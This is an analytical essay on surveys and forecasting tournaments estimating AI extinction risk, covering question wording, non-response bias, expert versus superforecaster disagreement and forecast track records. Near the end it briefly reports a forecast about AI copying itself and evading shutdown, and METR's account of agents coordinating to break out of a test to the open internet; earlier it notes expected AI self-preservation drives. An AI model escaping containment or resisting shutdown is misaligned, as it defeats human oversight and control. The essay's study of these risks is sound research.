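Rounding helps explain how the AI Impacts median could double between 2023 and 2024 while other measures moved much less. If the median respondent's estimate goes from 7% to 8%, they may write 5% one year and 10% the next. Rounding also affects the share of people who give at least 10%, because that share includes everyone who rounded up from 8% or 9%.

High answers can also mislead, because some people write 50% when they mean that they have no idea. If one respondent in ten did so, those answers alone would contribute five percentage points to the mean. Such answers mostly affect the mean, unlike rounding at the low end, which mostly affects the median.

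Some questionnaires offer ranges, such as 40–60%, instead of a blank box. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used this format when it adapted the general AI Impacts wording for the audience of an event at Harvard University. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range and the mean was 50.5%, about three times the mean among AI researchers in 2023.

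Bins can raise estimates in two ways. People may choose a middle bin because they take it for the normal answer, and analysts have to count everyone in a bin at its midpoint. If the lowest bin ran from 0 to 20%, for example, somebody who thought the risk was one in a million would count as 10%. But the paper lists other possible reasons for the gap: the organisers had added a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded", more than two years had passed since the AI Impacts survey, and the audience had chosen to attend an event about the danger. So nobody can tell how much the bins mattered.

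AI Impacts uses bins for some questions too. When it asked in 2023 whether users would be able to learn the true reasons for an AI system's choices by 2028, 26% of respondents chose "very unlikely", which covered everything below 10%. A researcher who meant 9% and one who meant one in a billion would have given the same answer. This matters little for that question, but bins this wide would be useless for distinguishing between small risks of extinction.

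### How both headline surveys can be right

A researcher might give AI a 10% chance of causing human extinction and a 95% chance of causing harmful misinformation, and worry most about misinformation. She could truthfully give AI Impacts her extinction estimate and tell the UCL team that misinformation is her main worry. The same 100 researchers would produce both headline results if 51 gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance and only three named extinction as their main worry.

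The imaginary researcher's answers are consistent but may seem odd. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people means 800 million expected deaths, far more than misinformation is likely to cause. If she worried in proportion to expected deaths, she would have named extinction. She may be thinking of disempowerment without deaths, or of a disaster centuries away, since the general AI Impacts wording sets no deadline. She may worry more about harm she can see or do something about. Or she may have written 10% without believing it firmly enough for it to affect her worries, in which case the UCL answer is the better guide to how seriously she takes the danger. The two surveys can't show which explanation is most common, because neither asked both questions.

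Members of the MIT Delphi panel chose their top concerns and also rated the severity of risks, but the two rankings differed. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* suggests that risks outside the members' own fields may have come to mind more easily when they chose their top concerns, or that they may have cared about harms the severity scale didn't measure.

Open-ended questions can reveal worries that the writers of a list didn't think of. In the UCL survey, 5.4% of answers were about people misunderstanding AI, according to Karanam. One respondent complained of "the inability of people to recognize that current AI is not intelligent". None of the eleven scenarios in the AI Impacts survey covers this. But people answering an open-ended question write only what comes to mind first, and a list can remind them of other dangers they would take seriously. In the UCL survey,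 nearly nine times as many people ticked misinformation on a list as wrote about it unprompted. If a list had increased mentions of existential risk by the same factor, the 3.4% would have become about 30%, though a list may not affect answers about extinction in the same way.

### Does the question promote the idea it measures?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 AI Impacts questionnaire and declined to answer it. He told Scientific American that asking for the probability of extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence. He also objected that some questions tell respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will be built, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion.

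Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, later regretted completing the survey. He complained that it invited speculation about extinction without specifying how AI would cause it, and that such vague ideas distract people from more urgent problems. Scientific American also reported that AI Impacts had received money from supporters of effective altruism, a philosophical movement that has funded campaigns about AI's existential risks, and that some researchers suspected the money had influenced the survey's wording.

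Grace replied that people need to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. In the AI Impacts *FAQ*, she adds that people often used to claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. This would be very reassuring if true, she says, but only a survey that mentions extinction can check it. She also says that such research is easy to fund, so the team has little reason to please anyone.

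Her reply justifies asking the question but doesn't show that the question had no effect on the answers. The survey's results are better evidence against parts of the criticism. The five-outcome question assumes that HLMI will exist, yet it drew lower answers than the direct questions, which don't make that assumption. Van Erven wanted a mechanism, but the only wording that names one drew the highest answers, so a more specific question might produce more alarming headlines.

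AI Impacts has also tested whether a less alarming context changes people's answers. In 2023 it gave half the people who were asked about priorities for safety research an extra example, about bias in AI systems, and they answered no differently from the other half. About half of all respondents rated everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before the survey first mentioned extinction. The team has published the anonymised answers, so anyone could check whether these respondents gave lower estimates of the risk of extinction than the rest. The test would be imperfect, because the list of dangers also included engineered viruses and a powerful AI that causes a catastrophe.

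Dietterich's stronger objection is that respondents probably don't analyse the risk carefully before they answer, which no change of wording would fix. He would prefer to fund detailed studies of each risk and benefit. Grace agrees that the survey's numbers are rough estimates and that more careful work is needed.

### An experiment with AI researchers

A research team could measure most of these effects at once by randomly dividing one list of AI researchers into groups. It would need four groups to separate the effect of answering in odds from the effect of the lightning example. Two would answer in percentages and two in the form "1 in X". One group in each pair would first see the chances of familiar rare events. If only the groups that saw these examples gave tiny estimates, the examples would be responsible rather than the answer format.

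Every group should also estimate a few rare risks that aren't among the examples and whose frequencies are known, such as the chance of dying in a plane crash. If researchers overestimate those risks a thousandfold when answering in percentages but get them nearly right when answering in odds, their percentages for extinction are less trustworthy. If they are equally accurate in both formats, the case against percentages is much weaker.

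The team should split the extinction question as well. Some respondents would estimate the chance of extinction alone, others the chance of disempowerment alone, and others the chance of either. To test the effect of naming a cause, one group would divide its total between loss of control, deliberate misuse and everything else, while another would give only a total. Half the respondents should answer the open-ended question about their greatest worry first, and the other half should answer it last. Comparing the halves would show whether estimating the chance of extinction makes people more likely to name it as their main worry. Asking the same people both questions would also show how many of those who give extinction at least a 10% chance worry most about something else.

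Smaller effects take more people to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 47% and 51%, as in the 2023 wordings, the team would need about 2,450 people in each of two groups, which is more in total than AI Impacts has ever had. A ten-point difference would need only about 390 in each group, and an effect as large as the one with lightning would be obvious with far fewer.

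At the end, the team should show respondents the same question in the other format and let them change their answers. Grace predicts that people wouldn't stay with the very low numbers once they thought about them. If most researchers who wrote 5% changed it to one in a million after seeing the odds, and still preferred that answer a month later, her prediction would be wrong, and the median from the AI Impacts surveys would need a very different interpretation.

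## Who is asked and who answers

A survey records only the opinions of the people who answer it, however well its questions are worded. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for its 2024 survey and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. If the people who replied think differently from those who didn't, the results will be wrong however many replies there are. Statisticians call this non-response bias.

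A low response rate biases a survey only if people's opinions affect whether they reply. If most researchers ignored the email because they were busy, and busy researchers think like everyone else, one reply in ten would be enough to describe the field. But researchers who find talk of extinction silly may not want to spend 15 minutes on a survey about it.

### How far the 51% could move

In the 2024 survey, 51% of those who answered gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance, but nine in ten of the people asked did not answer. The true share could therefore be anywhere from 5%, if none of the non-respondents would have given such a high estimate, to 95%, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is believable, so it's more useful to try plausible assumptions.

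If researchers who give at least a 10% chance were twice as likely to reply as the rest, their true share would be 34%. In a group of 1,000, the 342 with high estimates would return about 53 questionnaires if 15.4% of them replied. The other 658, replying at half that rate, would return about 51, so about a third of the group would supply just over half of the answers.

A milder assumption is that one non-respondent in ten stayed away out of dislike for such research, that none of these people would have given 10% or more, and that the other non-respondents think like the people who replied. The true share would then be 46%. The one in ten is a rough figure from AI Impacts, which in 2024 gave non-respondents a link to explain why they had declined. Only twelve of nearly 18,000 did so, too few to establish any percentage. Two of the twelve mentioned unwelcome consequences of the research,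 such as support for slowing AI down.

(Both calculations assume that the people AI Impacts had invited by mistake were equally common among those who replied and those who didn't.)

Readers disagreed about how much the 2023 survey's 15% response rate matters. One was inclined to believe the findings but thought so few replies should hardly change anyone's mind. Another, in a comment under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, thought the response rate "doesn't undermine the bottom line conclusions very seriously". How much it matters depends on the conclusion. Under the first assumption above, fewer than half of AI researchers would see at least a 10% chance of disaster, but a large minority would under either assumption.

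Non-response also complicates comparisons over time. The response rate fell from 15% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, while the share giving an estimate of at least 10% rose from about 47% to 51%. If people with high estimates had become 17% more likely to reply relative to everyone else, the share could have risen this much without anybody changing their mind.

The UCL survey is more exposed to this problem because its analysed answers come from only 4.3% of those invited. Katja Grace of AI Impacts also criticises the UCL team for excluding about 20% of completed questionnaires and for apparently not reporting any attempt to measure the bias. The first complaint is less serious than the second, because her own team removed 23% of its replies in 2024.

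### What AI Impacts checked

To keep people's opinions from affecting whether they replied, the team didn't mention risk in its 2023 invitation and described the topic as "the future of AI progress". The team also paid respondents $50, announced the survey in advance and sent many reminders. The payment gave people with no interest in the future of AI a reason to answer.

Few people left once they saw the questions. About 15% of those who looked at the survey answered nothing. They could see only the first three pages, and only the third mentions human extinction. Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the end. In the UCL survey, 30% of those who started didn't finish.

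AI Impacts then looked up personal details of many non-respondents, and Grace and colleagues report that most groups had replied at similar rates. Women were about two thirds as likely to reply as the average researcher, and they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. Only about one researcher in ten was a woman, so even if the share giving at least 10% differed by 20 points between women and men, correcting for women's lower response rate would change the overall share by less than one point. People who had taken their first degree in Asia were also less likely to reply, and they gave higher estimates of the risk, so correcting for that would slightly raise the survey's overall estimate.

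The most convincing check for bias in who responded comes from people who had thought little about the subject, since they are unlikely to have taken part to promote a cause. In 2023, AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "a little" or "very little" gave extinction or disempowerment a median probability of 5%, the same as the whole sample. Only 10.3% of all respondents had thought about it "a great deal". If all of them had given a probability of at least 10%, removing them would have lowered the share of respondents who did so from 47% to 41%.

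These checks make it unlikely that campaigners produced the result. They do less to rule out the possibility that people who dismiss the whole subject didn't reply. A sample that matches the field by gender, country and employer may still differ from it in opinion. Among researchers who have hardly thought about AI's future, the mildly curious may have been more likely to reply than the scornful. Most of the published checks also come from the 2023 round, while the 51% comes from 2024, when the response rate was a third lower.

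### The organisers' own views

The organisers' ties to the AI safety movement and its donors could affect who replies, what the team asks and how it reports the answers.

In 2022, Grace informally tested whether the logos on an invitation affected how many people replied. She sent invitations with different combinations of logos, including those of Oxford University, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and AI Impacts, and some with no logo. All the combinations drew replies from 8 to 9% of recipients before reminders. She says it wasn't a careful experiment, because she was changing other parts of the invitation too. Even a careful experiment could miss a bias in who replies if it measured only response rates. A safety organisation's logo might attract ten frightened researchers and put off ten sceptical ones, which would change the answers without changing the response rate.

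Grace responds to concerns about funding by saying that much of the money goes to the respondents. She argues that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias and then reintroduce it to please a donor. This is a good answer to the accusation that the team sells its results, but organisers who already think AI is dangerous may choose questions and headlines that reflect that belief without any encouragement from donors. AI Impacts publishes its questions and anonymised answers, which lets critics look for such choices afterwards. Inviting a few critics to help write the questionnaire would catch more of these choices.

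### People the invitations don't reach

AI Impacts invites researchers who have published at six leading venues. Companies at the frontier of AI now publish less there, so some of the best-informed people are unlikely to be invited. According to Portfolio, the team thinks researchers at those companies are probably under-represented in the 2024 sample. The MIT Delphi study has the same gap, with nine frontier company employees among its 272 experts.

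Adding the missing researchers would hardly change the overall result. If they made up another 5% of the sample and all gave extinction at least a 10% chance, the share of respondents giving that answer would rise from 51% to about 53%. Their answers matter because they have worked with systems that nobody outside their companies has seen. Whatever they know is lost in an average of 1,500 responses, so surveys should report their answers separately. Readers would still have to consider how the researchers' salaries and shares might influence those answers.

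Even if every AI researcher were surveyed and answered, there would be another kind of selection, because people choose their careers. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve, since someone convinced that AI would end in disaster might have chosen another field. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that selection works the other way, because people who expect AI to transform the world are drawn to AI research and give higher estimates of the danger. Both effects may be real, but no survey of AI researchers can show which is larger, because it leaves out the people who chose other fields.

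### Safety leaders and a Harvard audience

Two groups questioned in early 2026 gave much higher estimates than AI researchers had. In February, the organisers surveyed people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for those who lead work on threats to humanity's survival. The 59 who let the organisers publish their answers put the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at a median of 25% and a mean of 34%.

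The organisers acknowledge that these people do this work because they think the danger is serious. The effect of this selection is clearest in the low answers. The lowest answer from the 59 was 5%, while at least half of the AI researchers who answered the general wording in 2023 gave 5% or less. One critic complained that the guests didn't even represent people who worry about extinction, because the summit favoured one circle within that movement.

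The question also didn't mention AI. One respondent said most of their estimate came from the effects of technology in general, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Others disagreed about what "disempowerment" means, and one put extinction below 10%. The 25% therefore isn't these leaders' estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone, although most of them probably had AI in mind.

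The Harvard audience was even further from the research community. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a March 2026 talk by Nate Soares, based on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares wrote the paper with Greg Kestin, the physicist who chaired the discussion. About 180 people came, and 89 completed the survey both before and after. Only eight of them were academics with research or teaching posts, and more than eight were retired. Before the talk, the median answer among these 89 was in the 40–60% range.

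The paper's figures show how unusual the audience was. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When students surveyed 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024, about 40% agreed with the same sentence. Two years of progress in AI may explain part of the gap, but people who spend an evening at a talk with that title would not be typical of Harvard, let alone of AI researchers.

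### Does knowledge cause concern?

Worried people may be more likely to study AI risk, or studying it may make people worried. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* has the most direct evidence on this. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at the NeurIPS conference, and added doctoral students, some LinkedIn contacts and safety researchers from a fellowship programme. About 10% replied, and he analysed 111 responses.

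Field found two clusters of opinion. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. Many people fell between the two clusters. Since 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that those risks are generally overstated, at least 20% must have agreed with both.

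He also asked how well the experts knew certain ideas from AI safety, including instrumental convergence, the theory that advanced systems will protect themselves and gather resources whatever their goals. In the detailed results, 21% knew this idea well or fairly well, 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. At least 37% had therefore heard of it, but the paper's abstract gives the figure as only 21%, and other accounts have repeated the error.

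Respondents who knew AI safety ideas were more concerned. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. But the familiar group had only about 26 people, and the survey included up to ten safety researchers, who knew the terms and almost all rejected that claim. These researchers could account for much of the difference.

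Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. If he is right, explaining the arguments should make more researchers concerned. It is equally plausible that concern came first, because people who fear losing control of AI have more reason to read about scalable oversight than people who think the fear absurd. Working in AI safety could also lead people both to learn the terms and to worry. Field measured knowledge and concern at the same time, so his correlations would look the same whichever explanation is true. Knowledge of the terms is also an imperfect measure of knowledge of the arguments, since about half of his experts expected a drive for self-preservation to emerge, but fewer had any real knowledge of the term for it.

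His survey included a small experiment that could have helped. Each participant read one of four short texts, assigned at random so that existing worries couldn't influence who read what. Three warned about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI, included for comparison. Opinions barely changed, and the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. But only 87 people got that far in the survey, about 22 per text, and each spent less than five minutes reading. The experiment is evidence against large, immediate changes of opinion, but it provides little evidence about what a month of study would do.

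At Harvard, nine of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject raised their estimates after the talk, and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. No comparison group heard a different talk, and an audience that has just listened to an hour of warnings may feel some pressure to agree. To find out whether knowledge causes concern, someone would have to randomly assign researchers to a proper course on the arguments for and against, or to a course on something else, and question them again months later.

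### What language models add

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026), Kauk asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question in its general wording. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of the models' answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. When AI researchers answered the same question in 2023, the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0 to 70%. When Kauk asked the models for the most likely cause, 88% of the answers named loss of control over AI.

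These answers don't amount to 241 more experts agreeing, because developers train their models on much of the same human writing, which may include the AI Impacts results, and then adjust how the models answer. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Kauk concludes that the answers probably reflect training data and developers' choices rather than independent judgement. The models' close agreement is a reason for caution, because the people whose writing they were trained on disagree with one another.

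More expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Kauk says that more capable systems may know something about their own abilities, but that his data don't show this. Those systems could equally have absorbed more of what people have published about AI risk.

### A sample that would settle it

A better survey would invite fewer people and try much harder to reach them. The organisers could draw 1,000 names at random, cut the questionnaire to a few minutes while keeping the extinction question and the open-ended question about the greatest worry, and then follow up by telephone. If 600 people answered and 51% of them gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance, the true share for the whole list would be between 31% and 71% whatever the other 400 thought, apart from sampling error. With the 2024 response rate, the range is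 5% to 95%.

Grace suggests paying some respondents much more than $50 to see how much non-response affects the results. Suppose the organisers offered $50 to one random group and $500 to another, and the larger sum raised the response rate from 10% to 60%. If about half of each group put the risk at 10% or more, the people who usually ignore such surveys would seem to think much like those who answer them. If the share fell to around 35% in the better-paid group, the sceptics would have been right that less worried people are less likely to answer.

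The list of people invited should include staff at frontier AI companies who don't publish. Their employers would have to give names to an independent polling organisation that kept individual answers secret, and the organisers should invite enough of these staff that their results can be reported separately. The organisers should also randomly vary the sponsor named in the invitation and compare the answers each version gets. AI Impacts and the UCL team could run the survey together and agree on which figures to headline before seeing any data. Paying 600 people $500 each would cost $300,000, about three times what AI Impacts says it spent on respondents.

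## Whether experts' forecasts have earned trust

Even a survey that every AI researcher answered would show only what they believe. Their past forecasts are a better test of whether they are right. Experts and superforecasters have mostly underestimated AI's progress, but we can learn little from that about how well they judge its dangers.

### How to score a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a bill will pass by June, and it passes. Her score is:

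(0.70 − 1)² = 0.09

If the bill had failed, she would have scored 0.49. Lower scores are better, and an answer of 50% always scores 0.25. A single good score may be luck, so organisers average many scores.

Superforecasters earned their reputation in a contest that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, most questions were about world politics a month to a year ahead. The organisers chose questions for which a reasonable forecast would be between 10% and 90%. Success in that contest is therefore weak evidence of skill at forecasting events that are very unlikely or decades away.

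Forecasts of human extinction are hard to check. Suppose one person gives AI a 10% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and another gives it 0.1%. If humanity survives, their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.000001, so the second person scores better even if the danger really was 10%. Nobody would be left to score the forecasts after an extinction, so the only result anyone could see favours the lower number. That result would also come about 75 years too late to help a government decide what to do.

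### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite, from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other threats. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, described the tournament's four stages in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made forecasts alone, then revised them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then put the two groups together in mixed teams, and finally each team looked at the other teams' forecasts.

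The institute offered prizes for good written explanations. For forecasts beyond 2030, it also rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. A participant who guessed that the typical superforecaster would answer 0.4% did well if the superforecasters' typical answer was close to that. The hope is that people who understand everyone's reasoning also forecast better, but participants can score well by correctly predicting a group answer that is wrong.

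Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, gives these median forecasts:

| What AI causes | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Same | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
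| Same | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. But the experts in the tournament and the superforecasters gave almost the same probability, about 0.004%, to extinction from asteroids and other causes beyond human control, so the experts weren't more fearful about everything. For those causes, both groups could rely on data about the past.

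The groups were also fairly close on how fast AI would improve. The AI experts expected an advanced system, defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046, and the superforecasters expected one by 2060. They differed far more on the consequences. Karger says the AI experts saw a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters put it at 2 to 3%.

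Four months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that supported their existing beliefs, since nobody would soon prove them wrong. They point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. A sincere belief that only much more advanced AI will be dangerous would produce the same pattern, but it wouldn't explain why these people also overestimated how worried the other participants were.

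In comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, some participants gave simpler explanations. One remembered waiting more than a week for replies from a dozen mostly anonymous teammates, and another doubted that written comments suited such complicated subjects. A reader noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Another, quoting the full report, wrote that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Part of the gap between the two groups may therefore come from differences in who joined and who dropped out.

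People who did well at reciprocal scoring, which measures how accurately they predict other people's forecasts, gave lower estimates of extinction risk. The top fifth of AI experts gave a median estimate of 0.24% by 2100, but that group had only five people. Superforecasters scored better than experts mainly because they were better at predicting one another, and many of them already knew how their colleagues thought.

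Despite this disagreement, both groups gave AI the largest share when asked to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent different existential risks. The superforecasters apparently thought that the danger was small but that the world was spending too little to prevent it.

### Why the two camps disagree

In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with 22 people. Half were "concerned" AI experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other effective altruists. The other half were sceptics, including nine superforecasters. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the typical concerned participant.

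The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants said the project's arguments weren't why they had changed their estimates. The final medians still differed by a factor of more than 150.

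Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain their disagreement. Disbelief in powerful AI doesn't explain it either. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would do mental work better than people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.

They disagreed much more about what would happen next. The typical concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the typical sceptic by 2450. The sceptics put the chance of extinction or another severe harm from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. These figures are close partly because the list of harms included large falls in population or well-being that people could survive. But they also show that many sceptics think AI is dangerous and expect the danger to come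 later.

Different starting points lay behind this. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group noted that the arrival of humans wiped out large mammals on most continents, and feared that smarter machines could do the same to people. No forecasting question that resolves by 2030 can easily settle which starting point is better. One of the best questions the participants found would, on average, close only 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between the forecasts of a typical pair of sceptic and concerned participant.

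### The current panel

The institute's standing panel, LEAP, is a three-year project. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from industry, universities and policy, not all of whom answer each time. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts took part: 97 staff of policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. Most of the panel's experts are therefore not computer scientists. The wave also surveyed 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

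Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' answers for slow and rapid progress by 2030, scenarios much like those the economists considered. The overall forecasts come from Insider.gr.

| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
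|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Superforecasters, overall | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

The institute's summary says that rapid progress makes a catastrophe about five times as likely, while Insider.gr says that it roughly doubles the probability. Both are right for 2100, because the summary compares rapid progress with slow progress and Insider.gr compares it with the overall forecast.

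The institute's summary gives no figure for the public on this question, but it does for a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050. The public put the chance at 35%, the experts at 62% and the superforecasters at 70%. The superforecasters expect serious AI accidents and attacks, but doubt that one would kill 800 million people.

Participants in the 2022 tournament answered almost the same question about 10% of humanity. Since then, the experts' estimate for 2100 has fallen from 12% to 5%, while the superforecasters' has hardly changed, from 2.13% to 2.4%. The tournament's 30 AI experts were a smaller group with closer ties to effective altruism, so the fall doesn't show that experts have become less worried. It does suggest that the wide gap between experts and superforecasters in 2022 was largely due to which experts took part.

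### The record so far

AI Impacts' milestones are hard to score. In 2023, its respondents gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch and write a song indistinguishable from a popular musician's new release. That deadline hasn't passed, and someone would have to decide what counts as success.

For now, the best clue to whether the survey's forecasts deserve trust is how they have changed. The date for an even chance of HLMI moved closer in both the 2023 and 2024 rounds, by 18 years in total. Good forecasts shouldn't keep moving in the same direction, because a forecaster who can predict her next revision should make it now. The older forecasts were therefore probably too late, unless the recent ones are an overreaction. Sarma and colleagues found the same shift in prediction markets and in models based on computing power, so a change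 in who answers the AI Impacts survey can't fully explain it.

The tournament provides firmer evidence. By September 2025 the outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares them with the forecasts. Both groups had thought the AI results unlikely:

| What AI achieved by mid-2025 | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
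|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Scored as yes-or-no forecasts, the Olympiad answers have Brier scores of about 0.84 for the experts and 0.95 for the superforecasters, far worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. One miss proves little, because events with a 2.3% chance do happen. Four misses in the same direction are stronger evidence, though they aren't independent, because the same advances in language models led to all four.

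The experts' advantage on AI doesn't prove that they are better forecasters. On green technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off than the superforecasters. The experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. People who study a technology may tend to expect a lot from it, which would have made the experts more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen.

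Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and far more so than the public. But the typical participant did no better than someone who simply predicted no change, or that current trends would continue. These simple rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical participant's, which is a good reason to trust a group's median more than any one person's forecast.

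LEAP's forecasts have also been too low. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The set had only 15 problems, according to a comment under that post, so the forecast for 2026 missed by only about three problems. The model solved five, and the experts had expected about two.

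Something similar happened in spring 2026, when the panel forecast the longest software task, measured by the time it takes a skilled person, that AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The typical expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the testing group METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

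### Does underestimating AI mean underestimating the danger?

The forecasters' answers suggest that expectations about the pace of AI progress should affect estimates of catastrophe to some extent. The median LEAP expert gives a catastrophe by 2100 a 2% chance if progress is slow and a 10% chance if it is rapid. If someone accepts those figures and, for simplicity, considers only those two possibilities, raising her probability of rapid progress from 20% to 60% should raise her estimate of catastrophe from 3.6% to 6.8%.

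In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had already reached a threshold relevant to biological weapons, which most of the experts it surveyed hadn't expected AI to reach before 2030. The study's 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters estimated that recent AI abilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely.

The counterargument is that a programming test doesn't measure whether AI will have dangerous goals, whether people will give it control of anything important, or how well they will defend themselves. Some LEAP participants expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. The tournament results support judging AI's abilities and its dangers separately, because accuracy on the 38 settled questions barely correlated with people's estimates of long-term risk.

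In 2022, the superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than the experts did. In spring 2026, on a different definition, they expected it three years earlier than the experts, in 2047 rather than 2050. Yet their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 barely changed. They may have good reasons to think that society will cope, or they may have revised their forecast for advanced AI because events kept proving it wrong, and left their catastrophe forecast alone because nothing has tested it.

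Forecasters underestimated AI's abilities, so they should probably raise their estimates of danger, but by a factor of two or five rather than a hundred. Even if rapid progress were certain, the median LEAP expert would give only a 10% chance of the catastrophe by 2100. These errors cast more doubt on the smallest estimates. People who gave a 2.3% chance to something that happened within three years probably didn't know enough in 2022 to put the chance of extinction by 2030 at one in a million.

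### Events that could count as evidence

The best candidate, from the 2023 project, is whether METR or a similar body will find by 2030 that an AI model can copy itself, acquire resources and evade attempts to shut it down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, but Karger says that if it happened they would raise their estimate of catastrophe from roughly 0.1% to 1%. If it didn't happen, the concerned group would worry less, because years of progress would have passed without producing the abilities they fear.

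METR's account of the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 describes hundreds of agents coordinating to reach the open internet. Sceptics had asked for this kind of demonstration instead of theory. But the agents broke out of a test, which doesn't show that an AI system could survive a determined effort to switch it off, so the attack doesn't settle the question.

LEAP has produced other forecasts that people can check within a few years:

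| Event | LEAP's median forecast |
|---|---|
| AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | Even chance by 2030 (experts) or 2028 (superforecasters) |
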